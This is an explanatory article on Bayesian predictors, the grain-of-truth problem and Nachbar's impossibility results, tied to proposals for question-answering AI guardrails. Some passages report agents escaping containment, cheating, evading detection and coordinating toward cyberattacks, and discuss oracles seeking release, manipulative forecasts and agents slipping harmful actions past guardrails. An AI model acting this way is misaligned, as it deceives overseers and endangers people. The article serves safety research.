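# The grain-of-truth problem and predictor-based AI safety proposals

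## Bayesian predictors and the idea of a safe question-answering AI

A Bayesian predictor starts with a list of possible explanations for what it observes, assigns a probability to each, and revises those probabilities as observations come in. If the list includes the process that produces the observations, the predictor's forecasts come to match that process. Game theorists then say that its starting beliefs contain a "grain of truth". This condition is easy to meet for a coin toss but hard to meet when the predictor must forecast other predictors, whose behaviour depends on their own predictions. The grain-of-truth problem, which Kalai and Lehrer posed in 1993, is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses of Bayesian players whose beliefs range over that same class.

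The grain-of-truth problem is relevant to AI safety because some researchers hope to build powerful systems that only make predictions, and they often describe the ideal version of such a system as Bayesian.

### A predictor with three hypotheses

Suppose a commuter wants to predict whether her morning bus will be late. She considers three hypotheses: the bus is punctual (late with probability 1/4 on any given day), even (probability 1/2) or tardy (probability 3/4). Under each hypothesis, each day is independent of the others. These three hypotheses are her hypothesis class, the set of possible environments to which she gives any weight. Her prior is the set of weights she gives them before she has seen any buses, say 1/4 for punctual, 1/2 for even and 1/4 for tardy.

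She combines the three hypotheses into one forecast by multiplying each hypothesis's probability of a late bus by its weight and adding the results: 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 3/4 = 1/2. This weighted average is the Bayes mixture. On Monday the bus is late. She multiplies each weight by the probability its hypothesis gave to a late bus, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The new weights are her posterior. On Tuesday the bus is late again, and she repeats the update using Monday's posterior as the prior.

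| | Prior | After one late bus | After two late buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on punctual (1/4) | 25% | 12.5% | 5.6% |
| Weight on even (1/2) | 50% | 50% | 44.4% |
| Weight on tardy (3/4) | 25% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Forecast that the next bus is late | 50% | 56.3% | 61.1% |

The general formulas are as short as the example. Write ν(x) for the probability that hypothesis ν gives to a sequence of observations x, and w(ν) for its prior weight. The Bayes mixture ξ and the posterior weight are then

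ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x), summing over all hypotheses ν, and w(ν | x) = w(ν) ν(x) / ξ(x).

A hypothesis need not be a fixed rate of lateness. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) use "hypothesis", "model" and "environment" interchangeably for a rule that gives probabilities for the next observation after any history. They also explicitly assume that the class contains the correct hypothesis.

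Suppose instead that the bus is late on Monday, on time on Tuesday, late on Wednesday, and so on for ever. None of the three hypotheses describes this pattern. Because late and punctual days balance, the even hypothesis gains nearly all the weight, and the commuter's forecast settles at about one half and stays there. Had she given the alternating pattern a prior weight of one in a million, it would have held about two thirds of the posterior after twenty days, because it would have been right every time while the even hypothesis's weight relative to it halved each day. But a hypothesis that starts with a weight of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, because updating only multiplies the weight.

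### Scoring a forecast

Researchers in this field usually score forecasters by log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened.

loss = −ln p(what happened)

When the logarithm is natural, the loss is measured in nats. A forecaster who gave the outcome probability 1 loses nothing, one who gave it 1/2 loses 0.69 nats, one who gave it 1/100 loses 4.6, and one who gave it 0 has an infinite loss. The commuter lost 0.69 nats on Monday and 0.58 on Tuesday, for a total of 1.27. Since logarithms turn products into sums, this total is also minus the logarithm of the probability that her mixture gave to the whole sequence "late, late". *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) uses this identity to compare predictors over long stretches.

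Log loss also rewards honesty, at least in ordinary conditions, because a forecaster can't lower her expected loss by reporting anything other than what she believes. Scores with this property are called proper scoring rules. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that developers train large language models on log loss.

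Some loss is unavoidable. Even somebody who knew for certain that the bus was tardy would lose a little every day, because a probability of 3/4 is not a certainty. Kullback-Leibler divergence takes that part away. It is the average extra log loss that comes from forecasting with ξ when the true probabilities are μ:

D(μ‖ξ) = Σ μ(x) ln( μ(x) / ξ(x) ), summing over the possible outcomes x.

The divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. If the bus is tardy, the commuter's forecast diverges from the truth by 0.131 nats on Monday, 0.076 on Tuesday and 0.043 on Wednesday. If the bus alternates, the divergence stays close to 0.69 nats forever.

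### Every program on the list

The obvious remedy is a longer list. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed what is still the standard extreme, a list of every computer program. Imagine feeding coin flips to a universal computer as its program and watching what it prints. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the probability that the printout begins with x as

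M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. A particular program of 10 bits has about one chance in a thousand of coming up, and one of 20 bits about one in a million, so short explanations start with the most weight. Some programs use further coin flips as a source of randomness, as *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the obstacles to good reasoning by agents that are part of the world they reason about, explains. That is how chancy hypotheses such as the tardy bus get in. M doesn't look like a weighted average of hypotheses, but it is one: *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) proves that sums over programs of this kind and Bayes mixtures over a suitably broad class describe exactly the same predictors.

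No program can compute M, although programs can approach it from below. A cleverer definition could not have avoided this, because for every predictor that a program can compute, there is a computable sequence that it predicts badly. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this point in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, and Sterkenburg gives a short proof. The proof uses a program that repeatedly runs the predictor and outputs a symbol (0 or 1) to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. Any complete list of programs includes this one, yet the predictor loses at least 0.69 nats on every symbol it outputs.

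Sterkenburg concludes that Solomonoff's approach fails to deliver a predictor that is both universal and computable, and he doubts the stronger claims that it solves the problem of induction. Advocates of the approach treat it as an ideal to approximate. On either view, the opponent in Putnam's proof only needs to run a copy of the predictor and do the opposite of what it predicts.

### A system that only answers questions

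The safety interest in predictors comes from a worry about AI agents, which choose actions to bring about some goal. For nearly any goal, it helps to stay in operation, gather resources and avoid interference, so a capable enough agent will tend to do these things. People dispute this argument, but the behaviour of recent systems has given it some support. Bengio's September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, describes incidents from the preceding months in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to evade detection, and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified, including cyberattacks.

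In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a different kind of system, called Scientist AI. It learns to explain what it observes and assigns probabilities to its explanations, and it has no goals in the world that its answers could serve. They argue that a system can predict what agents will do without being an agent itself. They foresee three uses: a tool for human scientists, a guardrail that estimates the risk of harm from an AI agent's proposed action and blocks the action if the risk is too high, and an aid to research on how to build even more capable systems safely.

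*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the newest version of the case. In its proposal, developers fit the system to a fixed body of data and never reward it for what happens after somebody reads an answer. The paper argues that to cause a serious and difficult harm, the predictor would have to understate danger in a coordinated way across many answers. Such predictors are rare among all possible predictors, and nothing in the training favours them. The paper proves that the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, multiplied by the factor by which training might accidentally raise that share. This inequality is easy to prove, but so far there are only plausibility arguments that both quantities are small in a real system. The paper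 also lists requirements for one central step, converting raw text into statements from which the predictor can learn, but does not provide a finished algorithm. The incidents of 2026 are therefore clearer evidence against agents than for predictors.

Oracle AI is an older name for a system that only answers questions. Early proposals relied on confining the system to a single output channel. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) assumes that the system is arbitrarily intelligent and seeks release, and that at least one possible answer would eventually secure that release. Under these assumptions, a narrow channel doesn't ensure safety by itself, and safety has to come from how the designers reward the answers. Bengio and his co-authors address an earlier stage, seeking a training process that is very unlikely to produce preferences at all.

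The word "oracle" has an unrelated meaning in the theory of computation. Alan Turing studied imaginary machines that could consult an oracle for answers no program can compute, such as whether a given program ever stops. *Embedded Agency* likens such an oracle to a book of answers. A reflective oracle is a later, related mathematical device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that may themselves consult it. It is a tool for proving theorems about predictors, not a proposed source of advice.

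### When the answer changes the outcome

Oracle AI meets its first difficulty as soon as someone reads an answer and acts on it. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper that publishes an AI forecast of a run on a certain bank, while readers decide from the forecast whether to withdraw their money. In their model, publishing a probability p makes the true probability of a run

f(p) = p − (3/2)(p − 1/10)(p − 3/5)(p − 9/10).

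Publishing a prediction of 10 per cent makes the probability 10 per cent, and the same holds for 60 and 90 per cent. Each is a self-confirming prediction, one that comes true because it was announced. Accuracy therefore gives no reason to choose one over another, even though the choice matters to the bank's depositors.

Social scientists debated predictions that affect their own outcomes long before AI. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces the debate to Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1928 doubted that correct public predictions were possible, and to the 1954 proofs by Grunberg and Modigliani and by Herbert Simon that they can exist. Heitzig is concerned with cases where several answers would each come true. The system then needs a rule for choosing one, and a capable system could learn to skew that rule towards outcomes it favours.

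Scoring can make matters worse, because log loss rewards honesty only if the report doesn't affect the outcome. In the bank example, a forecaster expects to lose 0.33 nats by announcing either 10 or 90 per cent and 0.67 nats by announcing 60. The score therefore favours the two extremes equally, although one means a fairly safe bank and the other a nearly certain run. A false forecast can score better still. Announcing 7 per cent would make the real probability about 9 per cent and the expected loss 0.30 nats, which is lower than the loss from honestly announcing 10. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-confirming unless it lies at the very edge of the range. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, likewise finds that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world.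 In the extreme case, according to Rubi and Johannes in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead or a hostile superintelligence is in control.

How widely this concern applies depends on how the system is trained. A system that keeps learning from the results of its own published forecasts has the incentive described in the bank example. One that learns only from a fixed record can't improve its score by influencing a bank, which is essentially the reply Bengio and his co-authors make in 2026. The counterfactual oracle is another way to avoid the incentive, because its designers score it only on answers that nobody has read.

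Neither remedy puts the missing hypothesis on the list. The newspaper's predictor has the true environment in its class only if one of its hypotheses describes the readers. Because the readers respond to the forecast, that hypothesis must also describe the predictor, including its list of hypotheses. The grain-of-truth condition requires the prior to give positive weight to the true environment, including every other agent in it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes the infinite recursion that follows when each player's beliefs must cover opponents who are reasoning about that player in turn.

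For the commuter, failing the grain-of-truth condition adds 0.69 nats of loss each morning and some waiting at the bus stop. For a guardrail, it could make the estimate of harm too low and let a harmful action go ahead. Bengio and his co-authors grant in their 2026 paper that even an exact Bayesian posterior can be mistaken when no hypothesis is right. Their theorem measures danger by that posterior, so it leaves open whether the posterior recognises the hazards. Does a predictor without a grain of truth only become less accurate, with errors in no particular direction, or can its errors be systematic in a way that seriously harms people who trust its answers?

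## What a predictor is guaranteed when its prior contains the truth

If a predictor's prior gives the true environment positive weight, the total loss it incurs from not knowing which environment is the true one is bounded, however long it runs. The bound depends only on that starting weight.

### A ceiling on total divergence

Write μ for the true environment, w for its prior weight and ξ for the Bayes mixture. The mixture's probability for a history x is a sum with one term for each hypothesis, and one of those terms is w μ(x). None of the others can be negative, so dropping them gives

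ξ(x) ≥ w μ(x) for every history x.

*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) calls this property dominance. Suppose the commuter's bus really is tardy, a hypothesis she gave a weight of 1/4. The true probability of two late buses in a row is 9/16, so her mixture must give them a probability of at least 9/64, or 14 per cent. It actually gives them 28 per cent, because the other two hypotheses also contribute.

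Rearranging the inequality and taking logarithms gives

ln( μ(x) / ξ(x) ) ≤ ln(1/w).

The left-hand side is the predictor's total log loss on x minus the total loss of somebody who knew μ all along. The predictor can therefore never be more than ln(1/w) nats behind, on any history. (The same inequality holds for every hypothesis on the list, true or not, and it is most of what remains when none of them is true.)

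Averaging the left-hand side over all histories of n days, weighted by their true probabilities, gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence over n days. Since the left-hand side is at most ln(1/w) for every history, the divergence is also at most ln(1/w). *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), a thesis that collects most of the results in this area, shows this bound.

The last step goes from whole histories to single days. The probability of a history is a product of daily probabilities, and logarithms turn products into sums, so the divergence over n days equals the sum of the expected divergences on each day. The ceiling is the same for ten days and for ten million, so it also holds for the infinite sum:

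Σ E[divergence of the forecast on day t] ≤ ln(1/w), summing over all days t.

An infinite sum of non-negative terms can only stay finite if the terms shrink towards zero. The forecasts must therefore approach the true probabilities.

| Prior weight of the true environment | Ceiling on total expected divergence |
|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.4 nats |
| 1/1000 | 6.9 nats |
| 1/1,000,000 | 13.8 nats |
| 2^(−100), about 1 in 10^30 | 69.3 nats |

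Because the bound is logarithmic, it grows slowly as the prior weight on the true environment shrinks. A weight of 2^(−100) is smaller than 1/1000 by a factor of about 10^27, but its bound, 69.3 nats, is only ten times higher. A forecaster would lose the same amount by giving a probability of one half on each of a hundred days when the outcome was certain. If the prior gives each environment a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of its shortest program, the bound is K ln 2. Hutter (2006) argues in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* that no other prior with a short program of its own could improve on this by more than a constant.

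The proof used nothing about μ except its weight, so the days needn't be independent and the environment may keep changing forever. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on this generality because an environment full of other learners never stops changing. The difficult part in their setting is getting such an environment into the hypothesis class.

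### How many bad forecasts the ceiling allows

A bound on total divergence also limits the number of days with bad forecasts. When there are two possible outcomes and a forecast is off by at least ten percentage points, the divergence on that day is at least 0.02 nats. With w = 1/1000, the expected total divergence is at most 6.9 nats, so the expected number of such days is at most 345, over all time. An unlucky sequence could contain more, but a sharper inequality that Hutter reports in 2007 implies that the number is below 1,700 with a probability above 99 per cent.

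Decisions based on the forecasts are nearly as good as decisions based on the truth. Suppose each decision incurs a loss between 0 and 1, and someone who knew μ would have an expected total loss of 10,000. By Hutter's bound with w = 1/1000, the predictor's expected total loss is at most about 10,760. The ratio between the two totals approaches one as they grow.

The argument is simpler still if the true environment allows only one sequence. Suppose again that the bus alternates, and that the mixture gives this pattern a weight of one in a million. Whenever the forecast favours the wrong outcome, the mixture has given what happened a probability of at most one half, so ξ(x) at least halves. But μ(x) is 1, so by dominance ξ(x) can't fall below one in a million. Twenty halvings would take it below that, so the predictor favours the wrong outcome at most nineteen times over the whole sequence.

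The same reasoning shows that no Bayes mixture gives positive weight to its own opponent in Putnam's proof. Against that opponent, the predictor never assigns the actual outcome a probability above one half. If its prior gave the opponent any positive weight, this could go on for only finitely many days. Adding more hypotheses to the mixture can't change this.

### Forecasts of the whole future

The forecasts so far have concerned only the next day, but other questions are about the long run, such as whether the bus will be late more often than not. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that a Bayesian predictor can learn the answers to these as well. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and testing opinions*, state the theorem in terms of the largest gap, over all possible events, between the predictor's probability and the true probability given the history so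 far. If that gap shrinks to zero, the predictor merges with the truth. Leike calls this strong merging, since the events include ones that no finite stretch of observation could settle. His example is the claim that all ravens are black. If it is true, the predictor's probability for it approaches one, although the predictor has seen only finitely many ravens at any time.

Blackwell and Dubins assumed only absolute continuity, which is weaker than positive weight. It requires that any event to which the predictor gives probability zero also has true probability zero. Dominance implies absolute continuity, because ξ can't be zero where w μ is positive. The converse fails, as a counterexample from Leike shows. A predictor puts all its weight on a coin being fair, but the coin lands heads with probability 2/3 until the first tails and is fair only after that. The true environment therefore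 has zero weight. Dominance fails too, because on a run of n heads the predictor's log loss exceeds the true environment's by n ln(4/3) nats, which grows without bound. But tails eventually comes up with probability 1, and every forecast after that is exactly right, so absolute continuity holds. The expected total divergence is only 0.17 nats.

The behaviour of the ratio ξ(x)/μ(x) as the history grows helps explain why absolute continuity is enough. In the true environment, this ratio converges with probability one, and absolute continuity is equivalent to the limit being positive with probability one. Once the ratio has settled at a positive number, ξ and μ must give nearly the same probabilities to whatever comes next, however long the continuation. If the ratio falls towards zero instead, the predictor may still do well over short stretches, depending on how the ratio falls. Leike, drawing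 on work by Kalai, Lehrer and Smorodinsky in the 1990s, sets out the possibilities.

| Condition | What ξ(x)/μ(x) does | What the predictor learns to forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Positive weight | Never falls below w | Every event, with total divergence at most ln(1/w) |
| Absolute continuity | Settles above zero | Every event |
| Steady ratio | May sink to zero, but its daily change shrinks away | Events within any fixed number of days (weak merging) |
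| Slow decline | Sinks more slowly than any exponential | The same events, except on a vanishing share of days (almost weak merging) |

A predictor for a bus that is always late shows how the last row differs from the one above it. The predictor is certain the bus will be late except on days 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, when it gives even odds. It never stops making this mistake, so weak merging fails. But the mistakes become rare, with only twenty in the first million days, so almost weak merging holds. This weaker guarantee has some practical interest because Leike derives it for the speed prior, a computable relative of Solomonoff's M that penalises hypotheses for long running times as well as for length. The result covers environments whose probabilities a reasonably fast program can estimate.

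Writers define a "grain of truth" differently. Leike equates it with dominance, whereas Wyeth and colleagues require only absolute continuity and call the grain of truth "strong" when the weight on the truth is positive. For forecasts of the whole future, the requirement can't be weakened much further. Pomatto and colleagues show that a predictor that gives every finite history some probability can merge with the truth only if absolute continuity holds. They also point out that the guarantee assumes probabilities add up correctly over infinitely many exclusive events, not just finitely many. Savage's axioms for subjective probability don't require this, and two people can satisfy them, start with compatible opinions, see the same data forever and still disagree. Game theorists, who use the theorem to study when learning players reach an equilibrium, usually make the assumption without comment.

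### A coin whose true bias has weight zero

The commuter considered only three rates of lateness. A statistician would more likely allow every rate between 0 and 1 and spread the prior evenly over them. Then no single rate, including the true one, has positive weight. Does the predictor still learn?

For the next day, it does. Averaging over all rates, the mixture gives a particular history with a late days and b punctual ones the probability a! b!/(a + b + 1)!, and its forecast that the next bus is late is

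(a + 1) / (a + b + 2).

This is Laplace's rule, which gives 8/12, or 67 per cent, after seven late buses in ten days. The observed share of late buses approaches the true rate, so the forecast does too.

However, the total divergence no longer has a ceiling, though it grows very slowly. After n days, the data can determine the rate to within about 1/√n. All the rates in that band predict almost equally well, so together they can stand in for the true hypothesis, and their combined prior weight is roughly 1/√n. Substituting this weight for w gives ln √n, which is half of ln n. For a bus that is late three quarters of the time, Hutter's more exact formula gives a bound of about 3.4 nats after a thousand days and 6.8 after a million. The million-day bound is still no higher than the ceiling for a true hypothesis with a prior weight of 1/1000.

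Accurate forecasts of the next observation don't guarantee accurate forecasts of the whole future. Suppose the bus is late every day. After a thousand late buses, Laplace's rule gives a 99.9 per cent probability that tomorrow's bus will be late, but only 50 per cent that the next thousand will all be late, and exactly zero that the bus will be late for ever. More data raises the probability for the next thousand buses, but the probability for all future buses stays at zero. So absolute continuity fails, and this predictor merges with the truth only weakly. Changing the prior can't fix this for all coins at once, since, according to Leike, no single predictor merges strongly with every possible bias.

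Hutter would instead give positive weight to each rate that a program can compute, with more weight on simpler rates. Then 3/4 has positive weight again, so the fixed ceiling applies again. A rate that no program can compute still has no weight, and Leike shows that for a coin with such a rate, even Solomonoff's M merges only almost weakly.

Giving the truth zero weight therefore does no harm to short-range forecasts when the class contains hypotheses arbitrarily close to the truth. The uniform prior includes rates arbitrarily close to 3/4. The commuter's original list had nothing close to the alternating bus, so her forecasts stayed at one half.

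### A predictor that is only nearly Bayesian

All of this holds for the exact mixture. No developer has one. What developers have is a neural network trained to minimise log loss on a large body of text, and if the text comes from many different environments, the network with the lowest possible expected loss would be the Bayes mixture over them. A real network only comes close. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask how much of the guarantee survives. If the network's expected log loss in training exceeds the mixture's by η, they show that its total divergence in an environment of weight w is at most about

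ln(1/w) + η/w,

up to a constant factor of roughly 1.6. The second term can swamp the first. With η = 0.001 nats and w = 1/1000 it adds a single nat. With the same η and w = 1/1,000,000 it adds a thousand, against a ceiling of 13.8 for the exact mixture.

Their construction shows that this isn't an artefact of a loose proof. It takes an opening sequence that is certain in some rare environment but to which the mixture assigns very low probability, and replaces the network's next N forecasts after that opening with even odds. The damage hardly shows up in training because the opening hardly ever occurs there. All N forecasts are bad in the rare environment, but the extra loss, averaged over environments in proportion to their prior weights, is at most η.

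This worst case doesn't show that ordinary training produces networks with such gaps. But it does mean that a low average loss is poor evidence about how a model forecasts in unusual circumstances, which are often when people would most want a warning from it.

### No date by which learning is complete

Even for an exact mixture, the ceiling limits the total loss but not when it occurs. Suppose a predictor has two hypotheses about a bus. Under the first, which has a weight of 0.999, the bus is always punctual. Under the second, which has a weight of 0.001, it is punctual for 10,000 days and late every day after that. If the second is true, the predictor does very well for 27 years, and the weights don't change because both hypotheses make the same predictions. Then, on day 10,001, it gives a probability of 0.001 to what happens and loses 6.9 nats. This loss is ln(1/w), the most the guarantee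 allows, and the predictor makes no errors after that day.

The same argument applies from any day onward, with that day's posterior as the new prior. The remaining divergence is then at most minus the logarithm of the true environment's weight on that day. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* studies this remaining total separately from the total since the beginning. In the example, this bound is still 6.9 nats after 10,000 flawless days. Someone relying on the predictor can't calculate the bound without knowing which hypothesis is true.

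Solomonoff's M also makes few errors in total, but when it makes them is uncertain. When it predicts a sequence generated by a program, it makes at most about 1.4 wrong predictions per bit of the program's length. But Leike notes that its remaining uncertainty about the next symbol shrinks more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero.

A bound on the total number of mistakes is much less reassuring when a single mistake could be catastrophic. A commuter can tolerate a few hundred poor forecasts spread over a lifetime, but a guardrail has to recognise a catastrophic action the first time an agent proposes one.

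### Only the histories that happen

The expectations in the bound weight each history by its true probability, and when someone is choosing actions, those probabilities depend on the choices. Suppose the commuter could also take a train. She gives a weight of 0.9 to the train being slow and 0.1 to its being fast, and the two hypotheses agree about buses. Because she thinks the train is probably slow, she takes the bus every day, and nothing she sees on the bus changes the weights. If the train is fast, the theorem still holds, since her extra loss on what she observes is zero and the bound is 2.3 nats, but she goes on believing that the train is probably slow for the rest of her life.

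Leike proves the general version, that a Bayesian agent whose prior gives positive weight to the true environment learns to correctly estimate the value of the course of action it is following. The agent need not learn the value of actions it never takes, so it may keep avoiding a better option that it underrates and never collect the evidence that would change its estimate. Leike also shows that unlucky or adversarial priors can make such agents behave very badly.

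This limit also applies to a system that only answers questions, because people will ask it what would happen if they did something nobody has tried. Two hypotheses can fit the whole record equally well but disagree about the untried action, and then the answer depends on their prior weights. The operators of a counterfactual oracle therefore have to erase an answer unread from time to time, because otherwise the bound would not cover forecasts of what happens when nobody reads one.

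## Why the condition is hard to meet when agents predict each other

The bus in the earlier examples behaves the same way whatever the commuter expects. But the behavior of a person trying to predict her depends on what she expects, so her prior has to cover what he is learning about her. Game theorists ran into this difficulty when they asked whether players who know nothing about each other's plans would learn to play an equilibrium.

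### Learning to play an equilibrium

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, answered yes, under one condition. In their model, the same players repeat the same game forever and see every move. Each player knows her own payoffs but needn't know anyone else's, and she values a payoff in the next round at a fixed fraction, say nine tenths, of the same payoff now. A strategy gives the probability of each possible next move after every possible history. Each player starts with a prior over her opponents' possible strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule as she watches them play, and chooses the strategy that maximises her own expected payoff.

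The condition requires each player's private beliefs to satisfy absolute continuity, where the truth is the players' actual strategies. A grain of truth is enough to ensure this.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by doing so. Under the theorem, for any ε above zero, there is with probability one a round after which the probabilities of all future play are within about ε of those in some ε-Nash equilibrium.

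The proof first uses absolute continuity to show that each player's forecasts merge with the truth, as in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem. Since each player chooses a best reply to forecasts that are almost right, her strategy is almost a best reply to what the others actually do. Strategies that all meet this condition form, by definition, an approximate equilibrium.

*Belief Learning*, a survey article, adds two qualifications. The equilibrium is one of the whole repeated game, which usually has many equilibria if the players are patient. A player may also stay wrong forever about how the other would react to a move she never tries.

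Beliefs that satisfy the condition are hard to find because each player's prior has to include a strategy that depends on the other player's prior. Ann's prior determines what she will do, which Ben's prior has to include, and Ben's prior determines what he will do, which Ann's has to include. Wyeth and colleagues mention two ways to meet the condition that are of little use. A modeller can pick a Nash equilibrium and let each player consider only the other's strategy in it, but then the players have nothing left to learn. Or the modeller can let the players consider every possible strategy. That class contains the best responses, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give positive weight to every strategy in it.

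### Grim triggers in the prisoner's dilemma

Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example that does work. Ann and Ben play a prisoner's dilemma in every round, with these payoffs (Ann's first):

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ann defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If each round counts nine tenths as much as the one before, a payoff of 1 in every round is worth 10 in total, and a payoff of 3 in every round is worth 30.

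Each player believes that the other is using a grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until a chosen round or until either player defects, whichever comes first, and defects from then on. There is one such strategy for every round, plus one that never defects first.

The best response to any belief about this class is again a grim trigger. Once either player has defected, Ann is sure that Ben will defect forever, so she does better by defecting too, which earns her 1 per round instead of 0. Before then, both have always cooperated, and she only has to decide when to stop cooperating. A plan with a stopping round and permanent defection afterwards is in the class by definition.

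The round in which Ann stops cooperating depends on her beliefs. Suppose she is sure that Ben will cooperate in this round, but thinks that he will defect in the next with probability p and that otherwise he will never defect first. Defecting now gives her 5 and then 1 in every later round, which is worth 14. Continuing to cooperate is worth 30 − 18.9p, so she should defect now only if p is above about 85 per cent.

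Both players have a grain of truth under any priors over the class that give every grim trigger some weight. According to *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016), either both players then cooperate forever, or both defect forever from some round on.

They also remark that adding a single familiar strategy, tit-for-tat, breaks the class. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. For example, suppose Ann thinks Ben is equally likely to always defect or to play tit-for-tat.

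| Ann's plan | Worth if Ben always defects | Worth if Ben plays tit-for-tat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| Cooperate first, then defect for ever if Ben defected | 9 | 30 | 19.5 |
| Defect first, then cooperate for ever if Ben cooperated | 10 | 29.3 | 19.65 |

The last plan is the best. By defecting in the first round, she tests Ben's strategy and loses little. If Ben plays tit-for-tat, he retaliates once and she restores cooperation, losing 0.7 overall. If he always defects, she has saved 1. The plan's advantage is small but strict, so it is still the best if she also spreads a tiny amount of weight over the other grim triggers.

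No strategy in the enlarged class defects in round 1 and then cooperates in round 2. A grim trigger never goes back to cooperating after a defection, and tit-for-tat never defects first. If Ben's prior covers only this class, he is certain that a player who defects in round 1 will defect in round 2. When Ann cooperates instead, she does something to which he gave probability zero. This is worse than having a poor forecast, because he can't use Bayes' rule to work out what to believe next.

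One could add Ann's new strategy to the class, but would then have to check the best responses to every belief about the larger class, and so on. Leike et al. call the failure typical, because a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than the environment it reasons about.

### Three conditions that can't hold together

The prisoner's dilemma is a favourable case because in any single round defecting is the better move whatever the other player does. Matching pennies has no such move. Ann and Ben each show one side of a coin, and Ann wins if the sides match, while Ben wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium of a single round, each player picks heads or tails at random with equal probability. The game is a simple model of any contest in which one side gains by predicting the other, and the other gains by being unpredictable. An AI agent trying to get a harmful action past a guardrail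 would be in Ben's position.

Suppose Ann and Ben each believe that the other is flipping a coin of unknown bias, with a uniform prior over the bias. If Ben really were flipping such a coin, Ann's forecasts under Laplace's rule would converge to its bias. But whenever her forecast probability of heads isn't one half, her best move is to show the likelier side with certainty. She therefore shows heads with certainty in some rounds and tails with certainty in others, and Ben behaves in the same way. As a result, each player uses a strategy that the other's prior rules out.

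Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, pointed out that this obstacle stands in the way of deriving equilibrium from cautious beliefs. Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proved a more general version. Take any pair of beliefs, and for each player a class of strategies that the opponent regards as possible. For a large class of games, three conditions can't all hold:

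- **Learnability.** If both players use strategies from these classes, each learns to forecast the other. Good forecasts on all but a vanishing share of rounds are enough.
- **Diversity.** If a class contains a strategy, it also contains certain simple variations on it, and the two players' classes are about equally rich.
- **Consistency.** Each player's class contains a best response to her own beliefs.

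The biased coins satisfy learnability and diversity but not consistency. The same is true if each player thinks the other remembers only the last ten rounds, because the best response then has to remember more than ten. According to *Belief Learning*, diversity holds automatically for any class of all strategies within a standard complexity limit, such as all strategies a computer program can carry out.

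Nachbar's 2003 draft of the article explains the proof by pairing each strategy Ann might use with an "evil twin", a strategy for Ben that would give Ann reason to abandon hers once she had learned to forecast him. If Ann's strategy is deterministic, Ben's twin strategy is to predict which side she will show and show the other. She loses every round, although anyone who could forecast Ben would win every round. Even if Ann flips a fair coin, "always show tails" is an evil twin, because she wins only half the rounds when she could win them all.

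Suppose that, by diversity, Ben's class contains the evil twin of every strategy in Ann's. By learnability, Ann would learn to forecast the twin if she met it. For every strategy in her class, her beliefs therefore allow for an opponent against whom she would eventually want to abandon that strategy. A best response to her beliefs would include that switch, so no strategy in her class is a best response, and consistency fails.

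The grim triggers aren't a counterexample, since the theorem excludes games in which a player has a dominant move. Wyeth and colleagues spell out that, for each strategy that randomises, the theorem requires the class to contain a deterministic one that only makes moves to which the randomising strategy gives more than some fixed minimum probability. Their own class, built with reflective oracles, doesn't meet this requirement, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

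Settling for nearly optimal play doesn't help. The 1997 version largely left open the case where players both randomise and accept slightly suboptimal strategies. The later proof covers that case too, provided the strategies are close enough to optimal. This matters for AI systems because none of them optimises exactly.

However, the theorem shows only that a modeller can't have all three conditions at once, not that learning must fail. Kalai and Lehrer's result needs only that each player's beliefs cover what the other actually does. *Belief Learning* notes that in many games variants of the coin-bias learner converge to equilibrium even though their beliefs are inconsistent. Norman (2022) argues that Nachbar's learning requirement is too strong, because players need to be able to learn only the optimal strategies in the class, not all of them. He finds that this weaker requirement is compatible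 with consistency in many of the same games, including coordination games, in which players gain by acting alike. Depositors deciding whether to run on a bank are closer to playing a coordination game than matching pennies.

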